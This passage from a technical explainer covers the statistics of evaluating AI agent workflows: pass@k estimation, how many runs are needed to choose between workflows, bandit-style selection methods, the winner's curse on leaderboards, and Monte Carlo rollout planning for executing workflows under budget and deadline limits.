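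Raising the average success rate across tasks to the power k never gives a higher result than raising each task's rate to the power k and then averaging, so using the average success rate makes an agent look less consistent than it is. For pass@k, using the average makes retries look more useful than they are. If two tasks have completion probabilities of 0 and 0.5, their average of 0.25 gives a pass@8 of 0.90, but the true value is 0.50 because the agent never completes the first task, however many times it retries.

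Bjarnason and colleagues' runs on SWE-bench Verified show how large the difference can be. The table compares their estimates for two coding agents, based on ten runs of each task, with the estimates you would get from the average success rate alone.

| Average success rate | pass@5, task by task | pass@5 from the average | pass^5, task by task | pass^5 from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34.4% | 52.9% | 87.9% | 15.5% | 0.5% |
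| 63.5% | 76.2% | 99.4% | 49.1% | 10.3% |

Raising the average completion probability to the kth power is correct when the k attempts are at different tasks, each picked at random. If a user brings eight tasks picked at random from a large collection with an average completion probability of 0.75, the chance that the agent completes all eight is 0.75⁸, or 0.10. pass^8 describes eight attempts at the same task, so a high value does not mean that an agent will complete a series of different tasks without a failure.

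### Why more tasks cannot replace more runs per task

The subset estimates work only when k is at most N, but testers often want to know about a larger k. For example, a company might run each task 16 times and ask what 1,000 attempts would achieve. Singh and Singh (2026) prove in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that N runs per task determine the average pass@k only up to k = N. For larger k, the results are generally compatible with a range of values, even with unlimited tasks.

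A tester runs an agent three times on each task in two collections. In collection A, the agent's probability of completing a task is 0.25 for half the tasks and 0.75 for the other half. In collection B, the probability is 0 for one eighth of the tasks, 1 for another eighth, and 0.5 for the remaining three quarters.

| | Collection A | Collection B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with 0 successes in 3 runs | 21.9% | 21.9% |
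| Tasks with 1 success | 28.1% | 28.1% |
| Tasks with 2 successes | 28.1% | 28.1% |
| Tasks with 3 successes | 21.9% | 21.9% |
| pass@3 | 0.781 | 0.781 |
| pass@20 | 0.998 | 0.875 |
| pass^20 | 0.002 | 0.125 |

The three-run results are identical for A and B, so running a million more tasks would only give more precise estimates of the same four percentages. A fourth run of each task would start to distinguish A from B, because the share of tasks with no successes would be 16.0 percent in A and 17.2 percent in B.

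The reason is that n runs reveal only the first n *moments* of the distribution of completion probabilities. The j-th moment is the average of p^j over the tasks, which is also the average pass^j. With three runs per task, a tester can observe how often one, two or three runs all succeed, and so estimate the averages of p, p² and p³. These are enough for pass@3, because

1 − (1 − p)³ = 3p − 3p² + p³

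Expanding pass@20 the same way gives terms up to p²⁰, and the data do not contain their averages. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) traces the underlying fact to statistical papers from 1956 and 1963.

There is an exception when the agent always either passes both runs or fails both, across an unlimited number of tasks. Every completion probability must then be 0 or 1, so pass@k is known for every k. The theorem also concerns tasks drawn from a larger population. On a fixed benchmark, each task has its own p, which can be estimated from runs of that task, though poorly if there are only a few.

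Singh and Singh measured the ambiguity using public records of 10,000 runs per task. For a small Llama 3 model on competition mathematics problems, the pass@1000 estimated from these records was 93.3 percent. They then calculated how precisely pass@1000 could be determined from fewer runs per task, given an unlimited number of similar tasks. With 16 runs per task, it could be anywhere from 83.2 to 99.9 percent. With 64, the range narrowed to between 93.2 and 93.4 percent. On a set of school mathematics problems, 16 runs were enough to narrow the range for a larger model to between 99.5 and 99.8 percent. The width of the range depends on the whole distribution of completion probabilities, so no fixed ratio of k to n guarantees a narrow range.

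Those ranges leave out the sampling error from a limited number of tasks, but Singh and Singh also give a simple interval that includes it. Let F be the share of tasks with no success in n runs, averaged over the whole population. The share with no success in k runs is then at most F and at least F^(k/n). A tester can put a Clopper-Pearson interval around F and substitute its endpoints into these limits. The resulting interval is valid but very wide. For the small model, with 16 runs per task, it typically extended from about 58 to 100 percent for pass@1000.

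### What a fitted model adds

To get a single forecast, a tester has to assume something about the distribution of completion probabilities. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, assume that it is a beta distribution, whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. They choose the α and β that make the observed counts of successes most probable. The forecast is then

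pass@k = 1 − Π (j = 0 to k − 1) (β + j) / (α + β + j)

For the two collections above, a beta distribution with α = β = 1.5 matches the three-run results exactly but forecasts a pass@20 of 0.978, which is wrong for both. The error doesn't show up in the fit because the forecast depends on moments that came from the assumed beta shape rather than from the data.

The assumption can still be useful. Kazdan and colleagues tested their method on recorded attempts at programming problems, mathematics problems and harmful requests, and it predicted pass@k more accurately than two earlier methods. One of those fits a straight line to the logarithms of pass@k and k, and sometimes forecasts success rates above 100 percent. The new method also assigns each further run to the task with the fewest successes so far, because the hardest tasks largely determine pass@k when k is large. The tests on real data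 do not show how much of the improvement came from this choice and how much from the beta distribution. The method assumes that attempts are independent, so it does not apply to an agent that learns from the error messages of its previous attempt.

Singh and Singh found that the beta assumption failed badly on the school mathematics problems. Using 64 runs per task, it forecast that 0.001 percent of the problems would remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts, while the 10,000-run records implied between 0.09 and 0.38 percent. Nearly all of the unsolved share came from one problem, which the model solved in 13 of 10,000 runs. It solved every other problem in more than 20 percent of runs. A smooth beta curve cannot represent a single very hard problem far from the rest. The error in pass@1000 is less than half a percentage point, which would hardly matter to someone comparing average scores, but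 the forecast of how many problems would remain unsolved was too low by a factor of at least 85, which would matter to someone who needed that number.

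## How many runs it takes to choose between workflows

A team with two workflows for the same job usually wants to know which one to use. Choosing well takes fewer runs than proving that one workflow is better. The *gap*, Δ, is the difference between the two workflows' completion probabilities.

Suppose that, on tasks of a certain kind, workflow A succeeds 75 percent of the time and workflow B 70 percent. By the normal approximation, about 320 runs are enough to estimate either rate to within 5 percentage points at 95 percent confidence. With 320 runs of each, however, a significance test at the usual 5 percent level would detect the difference only about 30 percent of the time. Detecting it 80 percent of the time takes

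n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × ( p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B) ) / Δ²

runs of each workflow, which is 7.85 × 0.3975 / 0.0025, or about 1,250. But a team that simply adopts whichever workflow succeeded more often in the 320 runs will pick A about 92 percent of the time.

### Running both workflows on the same tasks

The figure of 1,250 assumes that the two sets of runs are independent. Running both workflows on the same tasks reduces it, because much of the between-task variance cancels. For each task, subtract B's score from A's. The result is 1, 0 or −1, and its square is 1 whenever exactly one workflow succeeds. If that happens on a share d of the tasks, the variance of the difference is d − Δ², and the number of tasks needed is

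n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − Δ²) / Δ²

If the outcomes of A and B were unrelated, d would be 0.40 and n would again be about 1,250. If A succeeds where B fails on 10 percent of tasks, and B succeeds where A fails on 5 percent, d is 0.15 and about 460 tasks are enough.

Pairing real runs of a single task doesn't make the comparison more precise, because the runs' random outcomes are independent. Pairing simulated runs can help if both workflows use the same random numbers. In the three-subtask workflow, any random numbers that lead to success with $4 also lead to success with $5, so the two budgets give different results in only 12.6 percent of simulations. The variance of the difference is then 0.110, compared with 0.219 for separate simulations, so about half as many simulations give the same precision.

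McNemar's test, the standard significance test for paired scores, uses only the tasks on which exactly one workflow succeeds. If the workflows were equally good, each such task would be equally likely to favor either. When all m of them favor the same workflow, the p-value is 2 × (1/2)^m, which first falls below 0.05 at m = 6. Srinivasan and Menzies (2026) therefore point out in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* that no gap smaller than six tasks can be significant. They analyzed public records of 34 agent runs on 48 software issues, where six tasks amount to 12.5 percentage points. Usually each agent succeeds on some issues where the other fails, and in simulations based on the recorded disagreements, a true gap had to be 20.7 points for the test to detect it 80 percent of the time.

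### What a wrong choice costs

Suppose a team runs both workflows on N tasks and adopts the one with more successes. It can pick the worse workflow only if the average difference is zero or has the wrong sign, which puts it at least Δ away from its true mean. Each difference lies between −1 and 1, a range of 2, so Hoeffding's inequality gives

Pr( picking the worse workflow ) ≤ e^(−2NΔ²/2²) = e^(−NΔ²/2)

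A wrong choice lowers the completion probability by Δ, and a right choice loses nothing. The expected loss is therefore at most Δe^(−NΔ²/2). Its derivative with respect to Δ is zero at Δ = 1/√N, which gives the largest possible value:

expected loss ≤ e^(−1/2) / √N ≈ 0.61 / √N

This limit holds whatever the gap is. The table shows why for N = 100.

| Gap Δ | Limit on the chance of picking the worse workflow | Limit on the expected loss |
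|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.010 |
| 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.044 |
| 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.061 |
| 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.027 |
| 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.003 |

The team is unlikely to choose the worse workflow when the two have very different chances of completing the task, because a large gap is easy to see. It may well choose wrongly when the gap is tiny, but then it loses little.

The limit is conservative because it holds for any relationship between the two workflows' scores on a task, even one in which exactly one of the two succeeds each time. If the runs are independent and the success rates are near one half, the worst expected loss under the normal approximation is about 0.12/√N, a fifth of the limit.

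A significance test makes sense when switching workflows is expensive or one of them has long worked well. Otherwise, it can lead to a poor decision. In the records that Srinivasan and Menzies analyzed, the leading agent cost $170.78 for the 48 issues, and a cheaper one cost $34.16 and solved seven fewer. The difference in issues solved was not significant, so they conclude that the data cannot establish whether the higher price is justified. But the best available estimate is that each additional solved issue costs $136.62/7, or about $20. If a solved issue is worth $500, the leading agent is the better choice, even if its score was partly luck.

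### The best number of runs

Let V be the value of raising the completion probability from 0 to 1, and let c be the price of a run. V is $100,000 for a single job worth that much, or for 1,000 jobs worth $100 each. Testing two workflows N times each costs 2cN, so the expected loss and the cost of testing together are at most

0.607V/√N + 2cN

Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives

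N = ( 0.607V / (4c) )^(2/3)

With V = $100,000 and c = $1, this is about 613 runs of each workflow. The runs cost $1,226 in total, and the expected loss is at most about $2,450. A team that trusts the normal approximation can replace 0.607 with 0.12, which reduces N to about 208.

For the 70 and 75 percent workflows, 613 independent runs of each would leave only about a 2.5 percent chance of picking the worse one, but a significance test on the same runs would miss the difference half the time.

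The best N grows more slowly than the value of the job. If the job is worth eight times as much, the best N is four times as large, and if runs cost eight times as much, it is a quarter as large. Published prices per run for 2026 differ by a factor of more than 100,000. *AgentOpt v0.1 Technical Report* (Hua, Karne and colleagues, 2026), which presents software for choosing the models in a workflow, gives the lowest prices. The table applies the formula with V = $100,000.

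| Kind of run | Price per run | Best number of runs of each workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Answering a question with search, average over 81 model pairs (Hua and colleagues) | $0.003 | about 28,000 |
| Multi-turn tool use with Claude Opus 4.6 (Hua and colleagues) | $0.30 | about 1,400 |
| Fixing a software issue, average over 34 agent runs (Srinivasan and Menzies) | $3.31 | about 280 |
| Replicating a machine-learning paper (Hugging Face) | $400 | about 11 |

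Published prices need checking. Srinivasan and Menzies recalculated costs from the recorded token counts and found that one leaderboard entry listed at $489.29 should have been $41.76. The leaderboard appears, from the logs, to have counted cached tokens twice. Prices also depend on which tasks the tester samples. An attempt cost $4.38 on average for issues that fewer than 30 percent of the agent runs solved, compared with $2.59 for issues of medium difficulty. Medium issues are the best for telling agents apart, but a tester who used only those would underestimate the cost of the full workload by about 20 percent.

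### Choosing among many candidates

With K candidates, the simplest plan is to run each one N times and pick the highest observed success rate. A candidate that is worse than the best by Δ or more beats it with chance at most e^(−NΔ²/2). There are at most K − 1 such candidates, so by the union bound, the chance of picking one of them is at most (K − 1)e^(−NΔ²/2). Setting this equal to the error chance δ gives

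N = 2 ln( (K − 1)/δ ) / Δ²

For Δ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is 600 runs per candidate with two candidates, 1,039 with ten and 1,519 with a hundred. The number per candidate grows slowly, but the total rises from 1,200 to 151,900. Most of these runs go to candidates that are clearly not the best, and several methods are designed to avoid this waste.

*Successive elimination* drops candidates as soon as the evidence rules them out:

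1. Run every remaining candidate once.
2. Update the confidence sequence for each one.
3. Drop every candidate whose upper limit is below another candidate's lower limit.
4. Repeat until one candidate remains.

If the intervals for all candidates hold at all times with confidence 1 − δ, then with the same confidence the method never drops the best candidate. The tester doesn't need to know the gaps beforehand. Suppose one of ten candidates succeeds 80 percent of the time, one 70 percent and eight 50 percent. With the simple confidence sequence that divides δ among all runs and candidates, the eight weak candidates typically drop out after about 400 runs each and the last two need about 4,600 each, for a total of about 12,300. Without elimination, the tester would need about 46,000 runs with the same intervals. A tester who knew beforehand that the gap was at least 0.1 would need slightly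 fewer runs with the fixed plan, which takes 1,039 per candidate, or 10,390 in total.

Most of the runs in this example go to the two closest candidates. Dimitrakakis and Lagoudakis (2018), in *Algorithms and Bounds for Rollout Sampling Approximate Policy Iteration*, report the same pattern in simulations that compare possible actions. Most of the effort went to actions with equal or nearly equal values, where the choice matters least. A tester can avoid this by setting a tolerance, as in the LUCB method, which repeatedly runs the current leader and the rival with the highest upper limit. It stops when the leader's lower limit is no more than the tolerance below the rival's upper limit. If the intervals are valid, the leader is then within the tolerance of the best candidate.

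*Successive halving* starts from a fixed budget:

1. Divide the budget equally among log₂K rounds, rounded up.
2. In each round, divide that round's share equally among the remaining candidates.
3. Drop the half with the lower observed success rates.
4. Pick the last one left.

With eight candidates and 1,200 runs, the first round gives each candidate 50 runs, the second gives the remaining four 100 each, and the third gives the last two 200 each. The two finalists therefore get 350 runs each, compared with 150 under an equal split. Zohar Karnin, Tomer Koren and Oren Somekh, who published the method in 2013, proved that the chance of missing the best candidate falls exponentially with the number of runs. Their proven limit is loose, though. If seven of the eight candidates are 0.1 worse than the best, the limit requires about 100,000 runs to bring the chance of a miss down to 5 percent, while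 the union bound for equal allocation requires about 7,900. Halving helps most when many candidates are clearly bad.

An *upper-confidence rule* decides after every run, or small batch of runs, which candidate to run next. In the version called UCB-E, each candidate's score is

p̂ + √(a/n)

where n is its number of runs so far and a is a constant. The candidate with the highest score runs next. With a = 1, a candidate with a success rate of 0.6 after 4 runs scores 1.1, and one with 0.8 after 25 runs scores 1.0, so the less-tested candidate goes first. When the budget is spent, the tester picks the highest observed success rate. The chance of error again falls exponentially with the budget, but only if a suits the gaps, which the tester does not know.

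These methods count runs, but a run of one workflow may cost far more than a run of another. Li and Cheung (2026), in *Learning with a Budget*, adapt successive halving by giving each round its own share of the money and running the remaining candidates in turn, so that all get about the same number of runs. They prove that the best candidate can be harder to find when the price varies unpredictably from run to run than when it is steady with the same average. Srinivasan and Menzies instead gave each remaining candidate about the same amount of money. This gives expensive agents fewer runs, and with a very small budget it can eliminate an agent that has never run.

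### The winner's curse

Suppose ten workflows all have a completion probability of 70 percent and a tester runs each 50 times. The standard error of each observed rate is 6.5 percentage points. The highest of ten independent, normally distributed rates is on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the highest-scoring workflow will score about 80 percent. With 200 runs each, it will still score about 75 percent. This overestimate is called the *winner's curse*.

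Choosing among the ten workflows does no harm here, because they are all equally good. But believing the chosen workflow's score can do harm, for example if it leads someone to replace an existing workflow that has a well-established success rate of 75 percent.

An ordinary confidence interval does not correct for choosing the winner. For a single workflow chosen beforehand, the 95 percent Clopper-Pearson interval from 50 runs lies entirely above the true 70 percent less than 2 percent of the time. For the winner of ten, this happens about 17 percent of the time. If the tester instead computes a 99.5 percent interval for each candidate, the union bound limits this chance to 2.5 percent, whichever one wins. The simplest remedy, which Adalat and colleagues used, is to run the winner again and report only the new runs.

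Readers of a leaderboard do not have fresh runs, so Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, use the published results to estimate how much the winner's score is overstated. For SWE-bench Verified, they draw 268 tasks at random, with replacement, from the 500 and rank the 173 entries again on this sample. They record how far the new winner's score on the sample exceeds its score on all 500 tasks. They repeat this 5,000 times, average the differences, and scale the average down to account for the full benchmark's larger size. They use samples smaller than 500 because the usual bootstrap, which would draw 500 tasks, can fail when entries are nearly tied.

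The two leaders had tied at 79.2 percent, and the method lowers this by 0.9 points to 78.3 percent. Other ways of resampling gave corrections of 1.1 to 1.2 points. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, and 7 of these increases were smaller than 0.9 points. The 500 tasks cannot separate the 13 entries in the leading group.

To check the method, Xu and colleagues split the tasks of 14 benchmarks at random, picked the winner on one half and scored it on the other. The average overstatement was 2.38 points before correction and 0.73 after. The correction can be too large when the true differences between entries are about as large as the noise. Halving the uncorrected overstatement takes about four times as many tasks.

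The problem also arises when software searches for a good prompt and reports the best score it found. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol that freezes the shortlist of prompts after the search and splits a separate set of questions in half. It uses the scores on one half to give each prompt a weight, then uses those weights to average the prompts' scores on the other half. It repeats this for ten random splits and computes an interval that allows for the uncertainty in both steps. In tests with 11 models on mathematics and law questions, the best prompt's score was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above the protocol's target, depending on the subject and the search method.

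Not all of that difference is luck. The weights barely favor the better prompts. At the setting used, a prompt that scores 35 percent gets only 5 percent more weight than one that scores 30 percent. The target is therefore close to the average of the whole shortlist, and the best prompt may really be better than that average. A fairer comparison is with another method in the same tests, which picked the single best prompt on one half of the questions and scored it on the other. The usual best score was 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than that method's score, and this gap is a better estimate of the winner's curse in these tests.

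### How the methods performed in 2026

Several studies tested how few runs are enough to choose between agents. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, took complete results from public benchmarks and revealed them a few tasks at a time. After each step, a rule declared one agent better, declared that it was not, or left the comparison open. A share of the tasks counted as enough if three conditions held:

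- No more than 5 percent of comparisons in each direction contradicted the full benchmark.
- No more than 5 percent ended before the sample covered every group of tasks roughly in proportion to its size.
- No more than 25 percent stayed open.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Share needed to tell which agent scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| AppWorld (using apps) | 585 | 15% |
| τ-bench (customer service) | 278 | 25% |
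| SWE-bench Verified | about 500 | 90% |
| SWE-bench Lite | 300 | more than 95% |

The main obstacle was that the rule often reached no verdict. With a quarter of SWE-bench Verified, it stayed within its error limits but left 94 percent of comparisons undecided. The requirement to cover every group greatly increased the share of tasks needed. On SWE-bench Lite, relaxing it by one task per group lowered that share to 75 percent. Testing only whether one agent led by more than 10 points took 35 percent of SWE-bench Lite. The high shares are therefore partly due to settling differences of one or two tasks, which matter little to someone who only has to pick an agent.

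Huang also tested running the cheapest tasks first. On τ-bench, the cheapest quarter of the tasks cost only 11.5 percent as much as the full set, but the sample never covered the three types of customer service in proportion, and several comparisons gave the wrong result.

Srinivasan and Menzies used recorded results to compare methods of spending a test budget. Running all 34 agent configurations on the 48 issues cost $5,399.89. They counted a choice as good if the agent stayed within a limit on running costs and was not significantly worse than the best agent within that limit. The table shows how much money each method needed to make a good choice 80 percent of the time.

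| Method | Spending needed |
|---|---|
| Successive halving | $354 |
| Rule that favors agents close to perfect accuracy at low cost | $379 |
| Tasks of medium difficulty first | $655 |
| Random tasks, all agents on each | $756 |
| Learned model that predicts which agent to test next | $942 |

Successive halving was the cheapest method on six of seven benchmarks and tied for cheapest on the other. On a programming contest benchmark, though, it cost $72.69, barely less than the $72.93 for random tasks. Adding refinements to the second method in the table made its choices worse on three benchmarks.

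The standard for a good choice was lenient, since 40 percent of pairs of agents on the software issues were statistically indistinguishable. With a quarter of the full budget, successive halving found the highest-scoring agent only 60.5 percent of the time, though its choices averaged just 1.4 points below the best agent. The method could also see the price of each run before paying for it, which is an unrealistic advantage. Without that information, it was the cheapest method on four of the seven benchmarks.

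Hua and colleagues tested search methods on workflows in which each step can use any of nine models. In one workflow, a planner passes a question to a solver with search tools, so there are 81 possible pairs of models. Testing all 81 on 199 questions cost $51.90. The best pair scored 74.3 percent and used one of the cheapest models, Ministral 3 8B, as the planner. When Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable of the nine, was the planner, it often answered the question itself without the search tools, and the workflow scored about 32 percent.

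The UCB-E rule, with a fifth of the full number of runs, found pairs that scored 73.5 percent on average and cost $12.49. Testing about a quarter of the pairs, picked at random, gave 72.3 percent for $13.37. On a mathematics workflow with 81 pairs, UCB-E scored 98.4 percent and random search scored 98.2 percent at a slightly lower cost. With only nine candidates, random search did worse, by 2.8 points on one benchmark and 5.3 on the other, because the random third it tested often included none of the good ones. A version of UCB-E that predicts missing results from patterns in the others scored only 65.3 percent on the question-answering workflow with the same number of runs.

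The winner's curse also affects these comparisons. The 74.3 percent is the highest of 81 averages over the same questions, each with a standard error of about 3 points. The next three pairs were within 2.2 points of it, so a search that chose one of them may have found a pair that is just as good.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-UCT*, studied a much larger set of 61,344 possible workflows for answering questions. Their method builds a workflow one component at a time and uses an upper-confidence rule to choose which partial workflow to develop. It subtracts a penalty for the predicted cost of the next full test, which is lower when the search can reuse saved results from earlier tests. Over five repetitions with the same budget, the final workflows averaged 69.6 percent on a measure of how closely their answers matched the reference answers, compared with 68.0 percent for the same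 search without the penalty.

The new method scored higher in all five repetitions, but in one of them both searches had picked the same workflow. Even five true wins would give a p-value of 0.0625. Each search fully tested only about 18 workflows, including the eight it started with, so the method had few chances to make a difference. Choosing branches at random scored 68.8 percent, better than the upper-confidence rule without the penalty.

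On school mathematics problems, Li and colleagues compared their method with AFlow, an earlier program that edits workflows based on their results. The new method scored 93.1 percent to AFlow's 91.6 at the smallest budget, and the two tied at the largest.

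## Simulating a workflow before each step of its execution

*Monte Carlo Portfolio Planning*, which Wang and colleagues introduced in May 2026, waits until each subtask is ready to start, then simulates the rest of the workflow before choosing how to run that subtask. A team that picks a workflow in advance doesn't know how the work will go. The right model for the fifth subtask may depend on how much money the first four used, and running several attempts at once may be worth the price only when time is short.

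### States, actions and the goal

The planner's *state* consists of the finished subtasks, the money left and the time left. A subtask is ready once everything it depends on is complete. An *action* assigns each ready subtask a model and 1, 4, 16 or 64 parallel attempts. The subtask is complete if at least one attempt succeeds. The options for the number of attempts can be far apart because each extra attempt raises the chance of success by less than the one before. If a single attempt succeeds 20 percent of the time, 4 attempts raise the chance to 59 percent and 16 raise it to 97 percent.

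The goal is to maximize the chance that the whole workflow finishes within the budget and by the deadline, regardless of how much money is left over.

Dynamic programming would find the best action exactly. It works backward from the end of the execution, using the equation

V*(s) = max over actions a of E[ V*(s′) ]

where V*(s) is the highest completion probability that any strategy can reach from state s, and s′ is the random state that follows the action. To solve the equation, a program needs the value of every state the workflow could reach, and a large workflow whose subtasks can run side by side has far too many.

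The planner replaces V* with a value it can estimate by simulation, scoring each action as if a *fixed policy* would make all later decisions. A fixed policy uses the same model and the same number of attempts for every remaining subtask. Combining three models with four possible numbers of attempts gives 12 such policies, which form the portfolio.

The planner then works like this:

1. List candidate actions for the ready subtasks, including the first action of every fixed policy.
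2. Remove the actions that cost more money or time than is left. If none remain, the run has failed.
3. For each remaining action and each fixed policy, simulate 64 executions. Each one draws the action's results, durations and prices from recorded runs, then follows the policy to the end. It scores 1 if the workflow finishes within both limits and 0 otherwise.
4. Score each action by its highest success rate with any policy.
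5. Carry out the action with the highest score for real.
6. Note which subtasks succeeded, subtract the money and time used, and return to step 1 until the workflow is complete.

The fixed policy serves only to score the current action. At the next step, the planner starts again from what actually happened.

### One decision by hand

Suppose the three-subtask workflow has a budget of $5 and a deadline of three hours. Each attempt at a subtask costs $1 and takes an hour, and the planner can make either one attempt or two in parallel. A single attempt has a 0.9, 0.8 or 0.7 chance of completing the first, second or third subtask. Two parallel attempts raise these chances to 0.99, 0.96 and 0.91. The deadline allows only one hour per subtask, so there is no time to retry a subtask that fails.

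| Attempts at the first subtask | Policy for the other two | Completion probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | one attempt each | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504 |
| 1 | two attempts each | 0.9 × 0.96 × 0.91 = 0.786 |
| 2 | one attempt each | 0.99 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.554 |
| 2 | two attempts each | 0, because it needs $6 |

The best score for one attempt at the first subtask is 0.786 and the best for two is 0.554, so the planner makes one attempt. If it succeeds, $4 and two hours are left. The planner then compares the options again and makes two attempts at the second subtask. The two fixed policies, followed from the start, would have had a 0.504 and a 0 chance of completing the workflow. By switching between them, the planner has a 0.786 chance, and no other way of spending the $5 does better.

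The planner has to estimate these probabilities by simulation. With 64 simulations for each row of the table, its estimates of the probabilities 0.786 and 0.554 have standard errors of about 0.05 and 0.06. With errors of this size, the planner would choose the wrong number of attempts about one time in 500.

The planner can also choose badly when its estimates are perfect. Suppose the deadline is four hours, which leaves time for one failed round. One attempt at the first subtask now scores 0.806 and two attempts score 0.837, so the planner makes two. But the best strategy starts with one attempt and completes the workflow with chance 0.897. It also tries the second subtask once, then decides how many attempts to launch based on the money and time left. The simulations use fixed policies, which can't adapt this way, so they undervalue starting with one attempt. Running more simulations would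 not help, because random error would lead the planner to start with one attempt about four times in ten with 64 simulations per pair, but almost never with a million.

### Why the planner matches the best fixed policy

Write V^μ(s) for the completion probability from state s if the fixed policy μ makes every remaining decision, and Q_μ(s, a) for the probability if the planner takes action a first and μ decides the rest. The candidates include μ's own first action. Taking that action and then following μ is the same as following μ from the start, so the best pair satisfies

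max over a and μ of Q_μ(s, a) ≥ max over μ of V^μ(s)

Replanning after each action preserves this advantage because the planner can continue with the policy used to score that action, and it switches only to an option that scores at least as well. Wang and colleagues prove, by working backward from the last decision, that the whole execution is at least as likely to succeed as under the best fixed policy. The proof assumes that Q is known exactly rather than estimated by simulation.

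It also requires every new plan to pursue the same goal as the old one, and replanning can do harm when the goals differ. Mortezaagha and Rahgozar (2026), in *Planning Ahead Under Rate Limits*, tested a scheduler that uses a constraint solver to choose a model and a starting time for each task. It plans with a single estimate of each task's duration instead of simulating random outcomes. On 20 random workflows, with three simulated executions of each, it finished 45 percent sooner than a rule that gave each ready task to whichever model would finish it first. But a version that never replanned was faster still, by 25 seconds on average (95 percent interval 9 to 43).

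The budget seems to have been the main cause. When the remaining work no longer fit within it, each new plan first minimized overspending, which moved tasks to a free model that could handle only one request at a time. Mortezaagha and Rahgozar then changed the scheduler to weigh overspending against speed. On 80 new workflows, this recovered about 72 percent of the lead that planning only once had held.

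### Rollout planning since backgammon

The idea of scoring an action by simulating what a simple policy would do after it is about thirty years old. In backgammon, a rollout estimates a position's value by playing it to the end many times with different dice. Tesauro and Galperin (1996), in *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search*, used rollouts to choose moves. For each legal move, a base program played both sides to the end of the game many times, and the computer made the move with the best average result. One weak base program lost to TD-Gammon, a strong program playing without lookahead, by an average of 0.52 points a game on its own and 0.01 with rollouts.

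Good moves in backgammon often differ in value by only about 0.01. Tesauro and Galperin estimated that finding the best one would take at least 10,000 simulated games for each of about 20 moves. They cut the total to tens of thousands by dropping a move during the simulation once it was very probably worse than the best move so far, or so close to it that the choice did not matter. Portfolio planning gives every pair the same number of simulations, so it could probably save time in the same way.

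Bertsekas and Castanon (1998), in *Rollout Algorithms for Stochastic Scheduling Problems*, studied a problem more like a workflow, a quiz with 20 questions. Each question has a reward, a chance of being answered correctly and certain times when it is available, and the first wrong answer ends the quiz. With only 20 questions, they could find the best possible strategy by dynamic programming and compare each method with it. In the hardest setting, always attempting the available question with the highest expected reward earned 41 percent of the best possible total. Rollouts that used this rule as the base policy earned 75 percent, and looking two questions ahead earned 81 percent. They calculated the base policy's reward with a formula, so sampling error did not affect the decisions.

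They also suggested scoring each choice with several base policies and keeping the best score, as portfolio planning does. Chang's *Stochastic Iterative Approximation for Parallel Rollout and Policy Switching* describes a similar method called parallel rollout. It too performs at least as well as the best of its policies, but it picks the best policy separately for each possible result of an action, while portfolio planning picks one policy for all results. Parallel rollout is more realistic, because a planner sees the result before it continues. In the four-hour example, it would raise the score for one attempt from 0.806 to 0.837, the same score as for two attempts. It needs more simulations, because each possible result requires its own set.

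A planner can serve as the base policy for a second planner. In *Solitaire*, Yan, Diaconis and colleagues tried this on a version of solitaire in which the player knows where every card is. Each move then has only one possible result, so one simulation per move is enough.

| Player | Games won | Average time per game |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 13.1% | 0.02 seconds |
| One layer of rollouts | 31.2% | 0.67 seconds |
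| Two layers | 47.6% | 7 seconds |
| Three layers | 56.8% | 1 minute 36 seconds |
| Five layers | 70.2% | 1 hour 45 minutes |

A human expert won 36.6 percent of 2,000 games. The result for five layers comes from only 200 games and has a margin of error of 8.3 points at 99 percent confidence. The time grows quickly with each added layer because each simulated move requires a full round of simulations in the layer below. With random outcomes, every layer would also need many simulations per move, so a second layer is rarely practical.

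*Multiagent rollout* reduces the number of evaluations needed when a planner has to make several choices at once. It makes the choices one at a time, using the base policy's choices for those not yet made. Five ready subtasks with 16 options each then require 80 evaluations instead of more than a million. *Multiagent Rollout Algorithms and Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proves that this method still performs at least as well as the base policy.

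In reinforcement learning, each step of policy iteration replaces a policy with one that chooses the best action at each state, assuming the old policy is followed afterward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) relates rollouts to AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess and Go. AlphaZero searches a tree of moves and uses a neural network to estimate the value of the positions it reaches. Policy iteration's guarantee of improvement applies when the estimate is the true value of some policy, but a network's estimate may not be.

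### The guarantee for a limited number of simulations

Suppose the planner evaluates L pairs of an action and a policy, with N independent simulations of each. By Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, the chance that at least one pair's success rate Q̂ is more than ε from its true value Q is at most 2Le^(−2Nε²). Setting this equal to δ gives

ε = √( ln(2L/δ) / (2N) )

So, with confidence 1 − δ, all L estimates are within ε of their true values. Let "chosen" be the pair with the highest estimate and "best" the pair with the highest true value. Then

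Q(chosen) ≥ Q̂(chosen) − ε ≥ Q̂(best) − ε ≥ Q(best) − 2ε

The first and last steps hold because each estimate is within ε of the true value, and the middle step holds because the planner chose the highest estimate. The chosen action is therefore at most 2ε worse than the best evaluated pair. That pair is at least as good as the best fixed policy, so the action is also at most 2ε worse than that policy.

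With 12 actions for a single ready subtask and 12 fixed policies, there are 144 pairs. For N = 64 and δ = 0.05,

2ε = 2 × √( ln(5,760) / 128 ) = 0.52

If the best pair has a completion probability of 0.9, the guarantee allows the planner to choose an action whose completion probability is 0.38. Reducing 2ε to 0.05 would take 6,927 simulations per pair, or about a million in all.

Even that would cover only one decision, and an execution with ten decisions could lose up to 2ε at each. Wang and colleagues do not prove a guarantee for the whole execution, which they point out would need accurate estimates at every state the workflow visits.

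### What happened with 16 to 256 simulations

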